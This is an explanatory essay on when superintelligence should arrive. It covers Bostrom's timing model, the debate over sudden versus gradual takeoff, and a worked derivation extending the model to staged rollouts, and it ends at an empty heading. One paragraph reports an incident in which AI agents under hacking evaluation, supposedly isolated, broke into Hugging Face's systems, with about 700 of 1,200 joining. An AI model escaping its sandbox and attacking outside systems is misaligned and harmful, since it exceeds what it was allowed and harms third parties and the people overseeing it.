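# One Launch or Gradual Deployment? How the Form of Superintelligence's Arrival Affects When It Should Come

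## What does it mean to choose a date for superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. People who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously tend to hope for cures for most diseases, and many also fear that a system nobody can control might kill everyone. Both the hope and the fear affect when superintelligence should arrive. Delay would allow more research, which might make the systems safer, but people the systems could have saved might die in the meantime.

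A common way to study this tradeoff is to suppose that somebody can choose when to switch on superintelligence, and to work out the best date. But superintelligence might instead arrive through many releases of gradually stronger systems, and then it is unclear which event anyone would be choosing a date for.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spent much of his career warning about human extinction. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) explains the tradeoff through a medical comparison. Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as other writers have, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes without superintelligence.

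He imagines a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly growing daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease continues in the meantime. When to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much they value distant years of life, how likely a better surgeon is to turn up, and how much better life would be after a cure.

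For AI, the better surgeon corresponds to safety progress, the research that lowers the probability of catastrophe. The disease corresponds to background mortality, the rate at which people die of ordinary causes before superintelligence can help them. Waiting allows more safety progress but exposes people to background mortality for longer.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, and some readers disliked the comparison. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a real patient has preferences and decides for himself, while Bostrom's analysis puts a social planner in his place. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision, but that somebody can still analyse the tradeoffs to inform it. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.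 He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that a failed launch, unlike a failed operation, kills everyone and leaves no descendants.

Bostrom openly adopts a restriction that bears on that last objection. He counts only the interests of people now alive, a stance he calls person-affecting. The alternative, which he calls impersonal, also counts all the future generations that might come to exist, which makes extinction the central concern. Most earlier work on the timing tradeoff took the impersonal view, as did much of Bostrom's own work, and Häggström finds the change very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether humanity lives in a simulation, whether aliens exist, and the moral status of digital minds. When an interviewer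 objected that in the worst case nobody would be born any more, Bostrom replied that the paper is about what would be best for "the currently existing human population", as Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reports. On LessWrong he added that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or as the one he holds all things considered, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view.

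The restriction affects the answers considerably. A LessWrong commenter rebuilt the simplest version of the model and let people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that shrinks by a tenth each year, launch could then wait eleven years instead of eight months. Whether a launch is a fair stand-in for a gradual process is a separate question from whose interests count, and even someone who accepts Bostrom's viewpoint entirely still has to answer it.

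### What would have a date

An operation takes place on a particular morning, but with AI at least three things could have a date, and they could happen at different times.

A developer may first attain a capability inside its laboratory, then deploy the system by letting other people use it. Integration follows when hospitals, companies and governments rebuild their work around the system. A laboratory could keep a system to itself for a year, and a hospital could take several more years to change how it treats patients. *Takeoff* usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers' definitions of takeoff can diverge if capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories before deployment.

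In the timing models, a launch is a single event that brings superintelligence into the world with its full danger and benefit. In a gradual rollout, superintelligence arrives through many advances, deployments and steps of integration, with no single launch date.

Bostrom uses "launch" to mean something closer to release than to invention. In his fuller models, he separates when AGI first becomes technically deployable from when somebody rolls it out at scale, with a deliberate pause between the two. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), written after he returned to the subject on a podcast in November 2026, also distinguishes developing the capability from putting it into widespread use.

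He declines, however, to define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because he says his considerations do not depend on where the line falls. This seems reasonable for a single launch, since somebody switches the system on whatever it is called. The vagueness matters more in a gradual rollout, because somebody has to judge which system in a long series is the one that could kill everyone, and a pause in the wrong place achieves little.

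### Footnote 7

Bostrom acknowledges in footnote 7 that the launch is a simplification, since superintelligence may arrive through a more continuous and distributed process with no specific moment of launch. He says that modeling a discrete launch makes the structural considerations easier to see, and that these considerations "should carry over to cases with more complicated deployment processes".

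Assuming a single launch date does make the model clearer. A reader can change the starting risk or the speed of safety progress and see how the date changes. In a model with forty releases, each with its own risks and benefits, the same tradeoff would be hard to see among the details.

The claim about carrying over is different because it is about models that Bostrom did not build, and he does not derive it. The mathematical appendices cover safety progress, discounting, quality of life, risk aversion, changing death rates and safety tests, and every model in them ends in a launch. The footnote is in version 1.0 of a working paper, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a later paper on the pacing of AI, still cites that version. The claim could still be true, because the results of simplified models often hold when the missing detail is added, but someone would have to add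 it to check.

### What a single launch bundles together

Bostrom's simpler models assume that people can launch AGI at any time, that background mortality stays constant until they do, that safety improves at a constant rate, and that nobody learns how safe the system is except through that steady improvement. He lists these assumptions and later relaxes several of them, but he does not list the assumption that AGI arrives through a launch. Assuming a launch means making five more assumptions, and a rollout could break any one of them without breaking the others.

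1. There is one date. Bostrom loosens this when he brings in safety tests, because the decision-maker then settles on a policy in advance (launch if the results look good enough, otherwise keep working) instead of a day. The policy still ends in one launch, and after it there is nothing left to decide.
2. Benefits come only afterwards. People die at the old rate until the launch, and if it succeeds the death rate drops at once. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the underlying choice, superintelligence or no hope of great progress, a false dichotomy, since AI well short of superintelligence might bring very large benefits. Bostrom does consider medical breakthroughs from such systems. He doubts that they would lower death rates quickly, given how long clinical trials and worldwide distribution take.
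3. People meet the danger once. The catastrophe happens at launch or it never happens, much as a patient who wakes up has survived the operation. Bostrom allows that weaker systems could make the world more dangerous beforehand, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. He treats that as a rise in background mortality, and the danger from superintelligence itself remains a single gamble.
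4. Safety progress depends on the calendar. In the basic model the risk falls by the same fraction each year, whatever anyone deploys in the meantime. Bostrom later lets the pace vary, with a burst of rapid progress once researchers have an AGI system to study and diminishing returns after that. Even so, the schedule runs with the passage of time. Releasing a weaker system to the public does nothing to speed it up.
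5. There is one decision-maker. Bostrom admits that he writes as if the world had a knob for the date, when in fact nobody has full control and different actors want different things. He discusses this at some length, but after the models and outside them.

A different medical case shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the patient's disease calls for a long course of a strong drug instead of an operation. The early doses may bring relief, but liver damage may add up from one dose to the next. Until that damage is past repair, the doctor can watch how the patient responds and reduce the dose or stop. If four doctors prescribe the drug without talking to each other, nobody controls the total dose. This patient also has a deadly disease, a treatment that could kill, and reasons both to hurry and to wait, but has no operation date to choose.

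### Three things "carry over" could mean

Whether Bostrom's considerations carry over to that patient depends on what one wants from the phrase.

It could mean only that the same two forces oppose each other. Waiting makes superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime whom it could have saved. This tradeoff exists in almost any imaginable rollout, provided that advanced AI is dangerous, that research makes it less so, and that it would save lives. But this is a weak result, because the two forces could balance next month or at the end of the century.

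It could mean, more ambitiously, that the same mathematical condition determines the best date. In a single-launch model, unless it is best to launch at once or never, the best time is when waiting slightly longer would lose as much through deaths and postponed benefits as it would gain in safety. This condition can apply to a rollout only if the rollout has a risk that falls as people wait, a moment at which they take that risk, and a death rate that changes at that moment. Some rollouts may have all three. If the danger and the benefits are both spread over twenty years, it is much less clear which quantities the condition would balance.

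Bostrom sums up his recommendation as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down during scaleup and deployment, when a brief pause could do the most good.

The same forces can lead to a different recommendation. Bostrom writes that if effective anti-ageing therapies came before the launch, the best launch date could move considerably later. People would still be dying while they waited, and waiting would still make the launch safer, so only the death rate would have changed. A rollout in which early systems cured a great deal of disease would be a similar case. Even the mathematical condition might still hold there but give a different date, because the numbers put into it had changed.

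The advice to pause just before full deployment can also be hard to apply. Suppose a company releases a slightly stronger system every few months. Waiting still has the same drawbacks and benefits, but no release is obviously the last one before full deployment, so the advice does not tell the company when to pause. Bostrom partly concedes this when he writes of "critical stages of scaleup and deployment", in the plural, though the models behind the advice contain only one such stage.

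Bostrom probably had the weakest meaning in mind. He writes of "structural considerations", tells LessWrong readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In that sense footnote 7 is very likely true, but it does little to settle the question of timing. Readers may well want more from the paper. Kulveit expected people to quote it in support of a vague sense that acceleration is desirable, and Bostrom replied that this prediction was plausible. Häggström writes that the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. A policymaker who acted on it would be relying on the recommendation, and for a gradual rollout the recommendation needs an argument that footnote 7 does not contain.

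## Will superintelligence arrive in one step or by degrees?

Footnote 7 would hardly matter if superintelligence arrived within a week, because a launch date would describe events well enough. If AI instead spends thirty years spreading through hospitals and offices while it improves, it matters a great deal whether a model of launches also covers rollouts. Researchers disagree about which kind of arrival is likelier. Some of them are also discussing different things, because AI can be fast in one respect and slow in another.

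### Three speeds

Capability, release and integration into the economy each have their own speed.

Capability tends to grow fastest where a system can practise without interacting with the outside world. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the takeoff debate, compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero played chess better than any human after three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades, because developers must try each version on real roads.

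A company can now add a new capability to a chatbot and put it in front of hundreds of millions of people the same day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that this tells us little about use, because "Deployment is not diffusion". Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 per cent of users turned to them on any given day.

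Integration can take far longer. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones, left the rest of the factory as it was, and gained little. It took about 40 years for them to work out that portable power let them rearrange the whole building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people.

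Capability and use can each grow quickly without the other. A laboratory might make a sudden advance and keep it secret. Use might also rise sharply while capability barely changes, because a product has become cheap or reliable enough. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* points out that smartphones and automated translation went from niche to widespread in less than a decade, and to many people the change felt sudden.

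The philosopher Dan Williams similarly separates the claims of people who expect superintelligence soon. They believe that AI will shortly automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterward. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast. Someone could accept all three views about where AI is heading but think one of the changes will happen more slowly.

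### The case for a sudden takeoff

The argument for a rapid takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. People currently choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. If AI took over most of that work, the next system would arrive sooner and do the work better, so the system after it would also arrive sooner.

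The loop could be so fast because it can run almost entirely on computers. A new way of training a model needs only chips, electricity and somebody to read the results, whereas a new drug needs trials that take 10 to 15 years and often thousands of patients. A company can also copy an AI researcher as often as its hardware allows, instead of waiting decades for people to be raised and educated. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) projects that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and later to hundreds of thousands.

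Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In July 2026 he told Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026) of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that his median estimate was for AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He points out that people have repeatedly announced barriers to deep learning, the method behind current systems, and that developers got past each one within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate for a barrier is that these systems need far more data than people do, but that this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data.

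Kokotajlo also complains that the companies are automating their own jobs first, when the world would be better off if they automated those last. That order could make the arrival abrupt for everyone else. He accepts that integration is slow. If capabilities froze at today's level, he expects society would need about 20 years to absorb them, with effects on the scale of the internet's. But he argues that much stronger systems could exist long before society had absorbed today's.

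Others close to the work give similar dates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. People at AI companies have an interest in making their product sound important, though Clark writes that he came to this view reluctantly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, holds a starker version of this view. He expects economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. He said this when correcting opponents who had described him as expecting growth to leap from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent. On his account, economic statistics would look ordinary until the last day, so they offer no reassurance now, but they cannot support his view either.

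The weak point in this argument is the loop's efficiency. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI will become central to AI development but predicts that friction will cancel much of the gain, since a company that assigns more agents to a problem also gets more repetition and waste. Progress would then be closer to linear than explosive. Narayanan adds that "self-improvement" covers very different achievements. In the modest version, a model proposes thousands of small changes, software tests them automatically, and the company keeps whatever works. In the ambitious version, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. An announcement that a model has built its successor could mean either, and only the second would clearly support a sudden takeoff.

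### Fast, with some years of warning

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-known alternative to Yudkowsky's picture. He called it slow takeoff, though it is slow only by comparison. He expects that people will build and use very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, and that these weaker systems will already have radically transformed the world by the time the strongest ones exist. Christiano writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI, since both sides expect drastic change after it.

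Christiano turned this into a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with more than 23 years to double at 3 per cent. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy would therefore already be growing faster than it ever has. The label is also confusing because Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, had reserved "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, with "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, according to a comparison by AI Impacts. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

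A takeoff that most people would call gradual can still count as fast by Christiano's definition. Suppose world growth rises to 5 per cent, then 10, 20 and 40 per cent in successive years, and reaches 100 per cent in the fifth. Output grows by only 94 per cent over the first four years, so it does not double over a four-year period before it doubles in a single year.

A deeper problem with using gross domestic product (GDP) to measure takeoff is that it can hide gradual progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part makes up 1 per cent of output, it can double three times and still add only 7 per cent to the total. The technology may therefore develop quite smoothly but have almost no visible effect on GDP until shortly before AI takes over most of the economy.

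An economic model from RAND, an American research institute, has a similar bend. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world where AI remains a tool with one where AI agents can replace workers and researchers. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, the agent economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. But in economies where agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, the advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045. Partial integration brings much smaller gains, so a steady rise in the share of research done by AI could lead to a sharp change in growth near the end.

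Sytsma does not offer these runs as forecasts. He assumes that people have solved the safety problems, and he defines the tool world as having a human bottleneck, so we should expect removing it to help. The exercise adds to Christiano's picture a reason to doubt that smooth causes must have smooth effects. Such a ramp might still leave one decisive test of safety at the top, but that depends more on learning than on speed.

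### Decades of diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a laboratory could set off any of this by itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to be transformative over decades. They describe four stages: researchers improve the methods, companies build products, early users try them, and institutions adapt. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software engineering, where people took up AI unusually quickly.

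Part of the reason is reliability. Suppose two AI agents each succeed on 70 per cent of a set of tasks. One does the same 70 per cent correctly every time, so a business can hand those tasks over to it. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing on any task, and because its failures are unpredictable, it is nearly useless without supervision. Both get the same score on ordinary tests. Narayanan's group measured models from three leading companies over about 24 months and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

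Even a reliable system may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. Someone still has to find out what the customer wants, decide what to build, and take responsibility for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its developer's own checks but, once hospitals used it, missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

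The economist Tyler Cowen takes a comparable view, arguing that human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect on annual growth to a rise from roughly 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent, according to a summary of his keynote in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political resistance as obstacles. Competitive pressure can push against these obstacles, but faster models do not remove them.

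People who expect a faster transition can point to two possibilities raised in *Lab vs. Life*, neither of which requires a breakthrough in self-improvement. Earlier technologies forced people to reorganise their work, but sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the work as it stands. And if most companies are slow to adopt AI, a few reckless ones might adopt it quickly and drive the others out of business.

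Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI produces benefits and risks only when people deploy it. This is close to obvious for medicine, since a cure helps no patient until it is used, but it is doubtful for catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. None of them was working for a customer. The damage fell far short of catastrophe, but the attack shows that an AI system can affect the outside world before any hospital or bank has adopted it.

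In 2025 the two authors acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. Narayanan likewise said in his 2026 keynote that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity. He does not think self-improvement would automatically be one. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate dimensions, none of which implies another.

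Their timetable describes how AI spreads if superintelligence never takes charge, because they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent. A reader therefore cannot simply apply their estimate of decades to the arrival of superintelligence, which they do not expect.

### Which change comes first

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, looks at order rather than speed in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which contrasts several hypothetical paths.

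On the path it calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then appears in a society much like today's, with the same institutions and hardly any experience of living with capable machines, and the economy changes afterwards.

In a turbocharged economy, the economic change comes before the intelligence explosion. AI systems take on larger and larger tasks in many industries, research speeds up but still needs people, and societies learn by trial and error how to handle agents of roughly human ability. Some people become trillionaires and a great many lose their jobs. By the time the intelligence explosion begins, the world is richer and stranger, and governments may be struggling to keep up. Forethought also describes a third path, in which AI first changes how people find information and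 make decisions.

Every path could end in the same superintelligence, but the paths differ in how much happens before it arrives. A silent explosion is much like Bostrom's launch, with a clear divide between the world before and the world after. On the turbocharged path, people receive large benefits, suffer new harms and gain experience before the most dangerous systems exist.

Forethought thinks that many people who plan for AI assume something like the silent path without arguing for it, possibly because it is easier to picture. Its researchers doubt that weaker systems will leave the world unchanged. They argue that technologies rarely advance in large jumps and that self-improvement looks more continuous than some stories suggest. They admit that their paths are simplifications too, because real changes would overlap and build up at different rates, and a "first" transformation is a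 convenient cutoff in a gradual process.

People may also be able to influence the order. Kokotajlo's group expects a sudden jump to superintelligence but would prefer a gradual rise. In its proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, hold AI at about the level of top human experts through the mid-2030s, and reach superintelligence in 2040. Change would still be fast during the delay, with the economy growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. The group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

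### What the evidence favours

Capability has grown quickly and, so far, fairly regularly. METR tracks this growth by estimating each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that this horizon is doubling roughly every four months and suggests that, if the trend continues, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold each year, through many small steps rather than a single leap.

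The measurements are becoming less informative as they become more important. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above that. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 might be hard to tell apart. If gradual progress gave way to a jump in that range, this test could miss it.

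Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI companies are automating their own work first. It does not establish that AI can now carry out the whole process of improving itself, because writing code is only one part of research and Anthropic is describing its own product.

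Outside tests of the remaining parts have been less impressive. Narayanan and colleagues gave AI agents machine-learning problems that human researchers had worked on for months but not published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists the study as "AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are a small sample, and with capability doubling every few months, agents may soon be able to do such research.

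Mathematics offers a possible counterexample. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has said he believes he found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then declared that "superintelligence is arriving". Mathematicians had not verified the proof when that report came out. If the proof holds up, it would be strong evidence that AI can do creative work. It would be weaker evidence about a takeoff, because a person also worked on it and because people can check answers conclusively in mathematics, unlike in most research.

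Adoption is broad but, where its depth has been measured, shallow. An August 2024 survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved it. Those figures are old for a field that changes so quickly. Forethought estimated that by late 2025 about a billion people used chatbots at least weekly, and the depth of their use seemed to be increasing. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the hard part of integration is still ahead.

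Slow integration, however, favours their view only over Christiano's. It is also consistent with the silent explosion and with Yudkowsky's view, since he expects growth to stay ordinary until the end. Christiano's position, the one in the middle, is the hardest to defend. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and superintelligence follows quickly, there is hardly time for world output to double over four years beforehand. Such a doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy is growing far more slowly. Christiano's sequence remains possible if self-improvement takes longer than Kokotajlo expects, because weaker systems would then have time to spread.

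Some economists think superintelligence will take much longer. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. Most of the post reprints a review he wrote in 2005, so it is better evidence of the argument's age than of what recent systems can do.

Sudden and gradual arrival should produce different evidence, and people would have to look for it in different places. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, matches each stage with a different kind of measurement, from benchmarks for capability to surveys and economic indicators for adoption. Gradual progress towards a turbocharged economy would show up in the later stages. Reliability would start to catch up with accuracy, people would use AI for more of their working hours, and output would accelerate in one industry after another while the strongest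 systems were still under development.

The signs of a jump would be found inside the AI laboratories. One sign would be a new model that scored far above the existing trend on many unrelated tests at once. Another would be a shrinking interval between model generations even as people contributed less to each, especially if AI were choosing the research directions as well as writing the code. A third would be a widening gap between a company's best internal system and anything the public can use. Outsiders can currently see little of this. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research clusters, partly so that other people can tell whether the work is safe. Without some such disclosure, the public might learn of a jump only from its effects.

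## When does a gradual rollout pose the same problem as a single launch?

If outsiders cannot tell whether superintelligence will arrive suddenly or gradually, it would help if the best timing were the same in both cases. Footnote 7 gives no argument that it is, but Bostrom's model provides the basis for a fairly strong one. The derivation below is a reconstruction and does not appear in his paper.

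### A timetable with one free choice

In the earlier example, a patient needs a long course of a strong drug. Suppose the doctor fixes the whole schedule in advance, with a small dose on the first day, a larger one six weeks later, and so on. The patient cannot change the doses or the gaps between them, and can only decide when to begin. Although the treatment lasts for months, choosing when to start it is very like choosing the date of an operation.

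A rollout could work in the same way if its shape is fixed, meaning the order in which the systems come out, the time between them, and what each one does for people's health if nothing goes wrong. The only choice left is then *d*, the number of years until the first system comes out. Delaying the first system by a year delays every later one by a year.

Let W(d) be the value of this rollout to someone alive when it begins. It counts the years of life that person can expect from then on, weighted by quality, discounted if later years count for less, and reduced by the chance of catastrophe at each step. Even a rollout with forty releases, each with its own dangers and cures, has one expected value for each possible start date. That value normally rises with *d*, because a later start gives safety researchers more time.

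Until the rollout begins, people live and die as they do now. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which makes background mortality, m₀, one in 40 or 2.5 per cent a year. Let B be m₀ plus the discount rate, and let q₀ be the quality of a year of present life. The total value of waiting *d* years and then starting is

V(d) = q₀(1 − exp(−Bd))/B + exp(−Bd)·W(d)

The first term is the value of the life people have while they wait. In the second term, exp(−Bd) is the fraction of people who live to see the rollout start, reduced further by any discounting, and W(d) is the rollout's value to them at that point.

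To find the best delay, take the derivative of V(d) and set it to zero. Every term contains exp(−Bd), which cancels and leaves

W′(d) = B·W(d) − q₀

The left side is the gain from waiting, the rate at which extra safety research makes the rollout more valuable. The right side is the net loss from waiting. B·W(d) is what people lose because some die before the rollout begins, or because they care less about later benefits. We subtract q₀ from this because those who wait are at least alive in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

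The number of steps does not appear anywhere in this condition. A single launch is the special case W = C(1 − p), where C is the value of life after a success and p is the risk of catastrophe at launch. If safety progress lowers p at a constant rate r, then W′ is C·r·p, and the condition becomes

p = B(C − A)/[C(B + r)]

where A = q₀/B is the value of carrying on without superintelligence. This is exactly the risk threshold in Bostrom's appendix on quality of life, the catastrophe risk at which a further delay stops being worthwhile. His rule for a launch is therefore one case of a rule that also covers rollouts of a fixed shape. That is a good deal more than the weak claim that safety and delay pull in opposite directions.

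For both launches and rollouts, the condition identifies turning points, and there may be more than one if safety progress comes in bursts. Finding the best start time would then require comparing the total value of starting at each turning point and of starting immediately.

### Two steps instead of one

An invented example shows how close the two problems can be. It leaves out discounting and counts all years of life equally. Safety progress lowers every risk by a tenth each year, so r is about 0.105.

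The first step is an AI system good enough at medicine to halve mortality, from 1/40 to 1/80 a year. If it came out today, it would carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. The second step, five years later, is full superintelligence, which lowers mortality to 1/1400 a year, Bostrom's figure for life after a successful launch. That step would carry a 60 per cent risk today, but even if the rollout began at once, researchers would have five years to reduce the risk to 35.4 per cent.

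Humanity has to survive both steps. With an immediate start, the chance of doing so is 0.8 × 0.646, or 51.7 per cent, so the total risk is 48.3 per cent. After a delay of *d* years, the two risks are p₁ = 0.2·exp(−rd) and p₂ = 0.354·exp(−rd), and the value of the rollout is

W(d) = (1 − p₁)·[80(1 − exp(−5/80)) + 1400·exp(−5/80)·(1 − p₂)]

The first term in the square brackets is the time people can expect to live during the five-year gap, about 4.8 years. The second is the 1,400 years they can expect after the gap, multiplied by their 94 per cent chance of living through it and by the chance that the second step goes well.

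The best time to start is about nine and a half years from now, when the gain from waiting longer equals the loss. At that point, waiting raises the value of the rollout at a rate of 25.6 years of expected life per year of delay. But each person also has a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying before the start and losing the 1,064 years that the rollout is then worth. That is an expected loss of 26.6 years per year of delay, or 25.6 after subtracting the one year they live through while waiting.

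The table compares this with a single launch that has the same total risk today.

| | Two-step rollout | Single launch |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk if it starts today | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Best start | 9.5 years from now | just over 9 years from now |
| Total risk at the best start | 19.4% | 18.6% |
| Expected years of life per person, with the best start | 848 | 917 |

The single-launch date fits Bostrom's own results, which give a wait of 9.4 years when the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety improves at the same rate. The single launch is worth more because the full benefit comes at once instead of five years later. But the comparison that matters for the footnote is between the start dates, which are only about five months apart.

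Using the single-launch model's date for the two-step rollout would also do little harm. The rollout would start five months too early, which would shorten each person's expected life by about three months out of 848 years. Errors in the starting risk matter far more. If that risk were 40 per cent instead of 50, the best wait before a single launch would fall from 9.4 years to 7.3, and nobody knows the starting risk to within ten percentage points.

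The dates differ mainly because of how risks combine. Suppose two steps each carry a 50 per cent risk, for a total of 75 per cent. If researchers halve both risks, the total falls to about 44 per cent, which is more than half the original, because some of the people saved at the first step die at the second. The total risk therefore falls more slowly than the risk of each step, which makes a slightly longer wait worthwhile in this example. If the same starting risk came from a great many tiny steps in quick succession, with the full benefit after the last one, the best start would be about ten years away and the total risk about 20 per cent.

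However, the calculation gives a date for beginning the rollout. In the two-step rollout, the single-launch model's answer of nine years is nearly right for the first step, but superintelligence itself arrives about 14.5 years from now. Anyone who took nine years as the date for superintelligence would be more than five years too early.

### Binder's earlier model

Damon Binder worked out a similar condition in 2021, in a model that Bostrom cites as previous work and calls minimalist. Binder was concerned with humanity's long-run survival, so his model does not count ordinary deaths, which the species survives, against waiting. Waiting is dangerous in the model only because something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, might destroy humanity first.

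The model needs just two quantities. One is δ, the yearly rate at which humanity faces extinction from other causes. The other is a(t), the probability that a superintelligence built at time t would be safe. If it is safe, humanity reaches a good future and the other threats end. If it is not, humanity dies out. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until t multiplied by a(t), and it is highest when

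a′(t)/a(t) = δ

If other threats carry an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a safe superintelligence by more than one part in a thousand.

The condition for rollouts applies again, except that δ replaces B and q₀ becomes zero, because a few more years of ordinary life have negligible value compared with the whole human future. If the risk from superintelligence falls at a constant rate r, the risk threshold is δ/(δ + r). With δ at 0.1 per cent and risk falling by a tenth each year, the threshold is just under 1 per cent, whereas in Bostrom's simplest model it is 18.6 per cent at the same rate of progress.

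Nearly all of that gap comes from the deaths each author counts. Putting Bostrom's 2.5 per cent into Binder's formula in place of 0.1 per cent raises the threshold to 19.2 per cent, very close to Bostrom's own.

Binder's model also has a single date, but it extends to rollouts of a fixed shape even more easily than Bostrom's does, because the chance of surviving a rollout is the product of the chances of surviving each step. With δ at 0.1 per cent, the two-step rollout should start in about 38.7 years, and a single launch with the same starting risk should come in about 37.4. Replacing the launch with a rollout therefore adds a little over a year, while adopting Binder's standpoint instead of Bostrom's adds about 29. As long as the shape of the rollout is fixed, people who disagree about timing would do better to argue about whose survival counts than about whether there will be a single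 launch.

### What the equivalence needs

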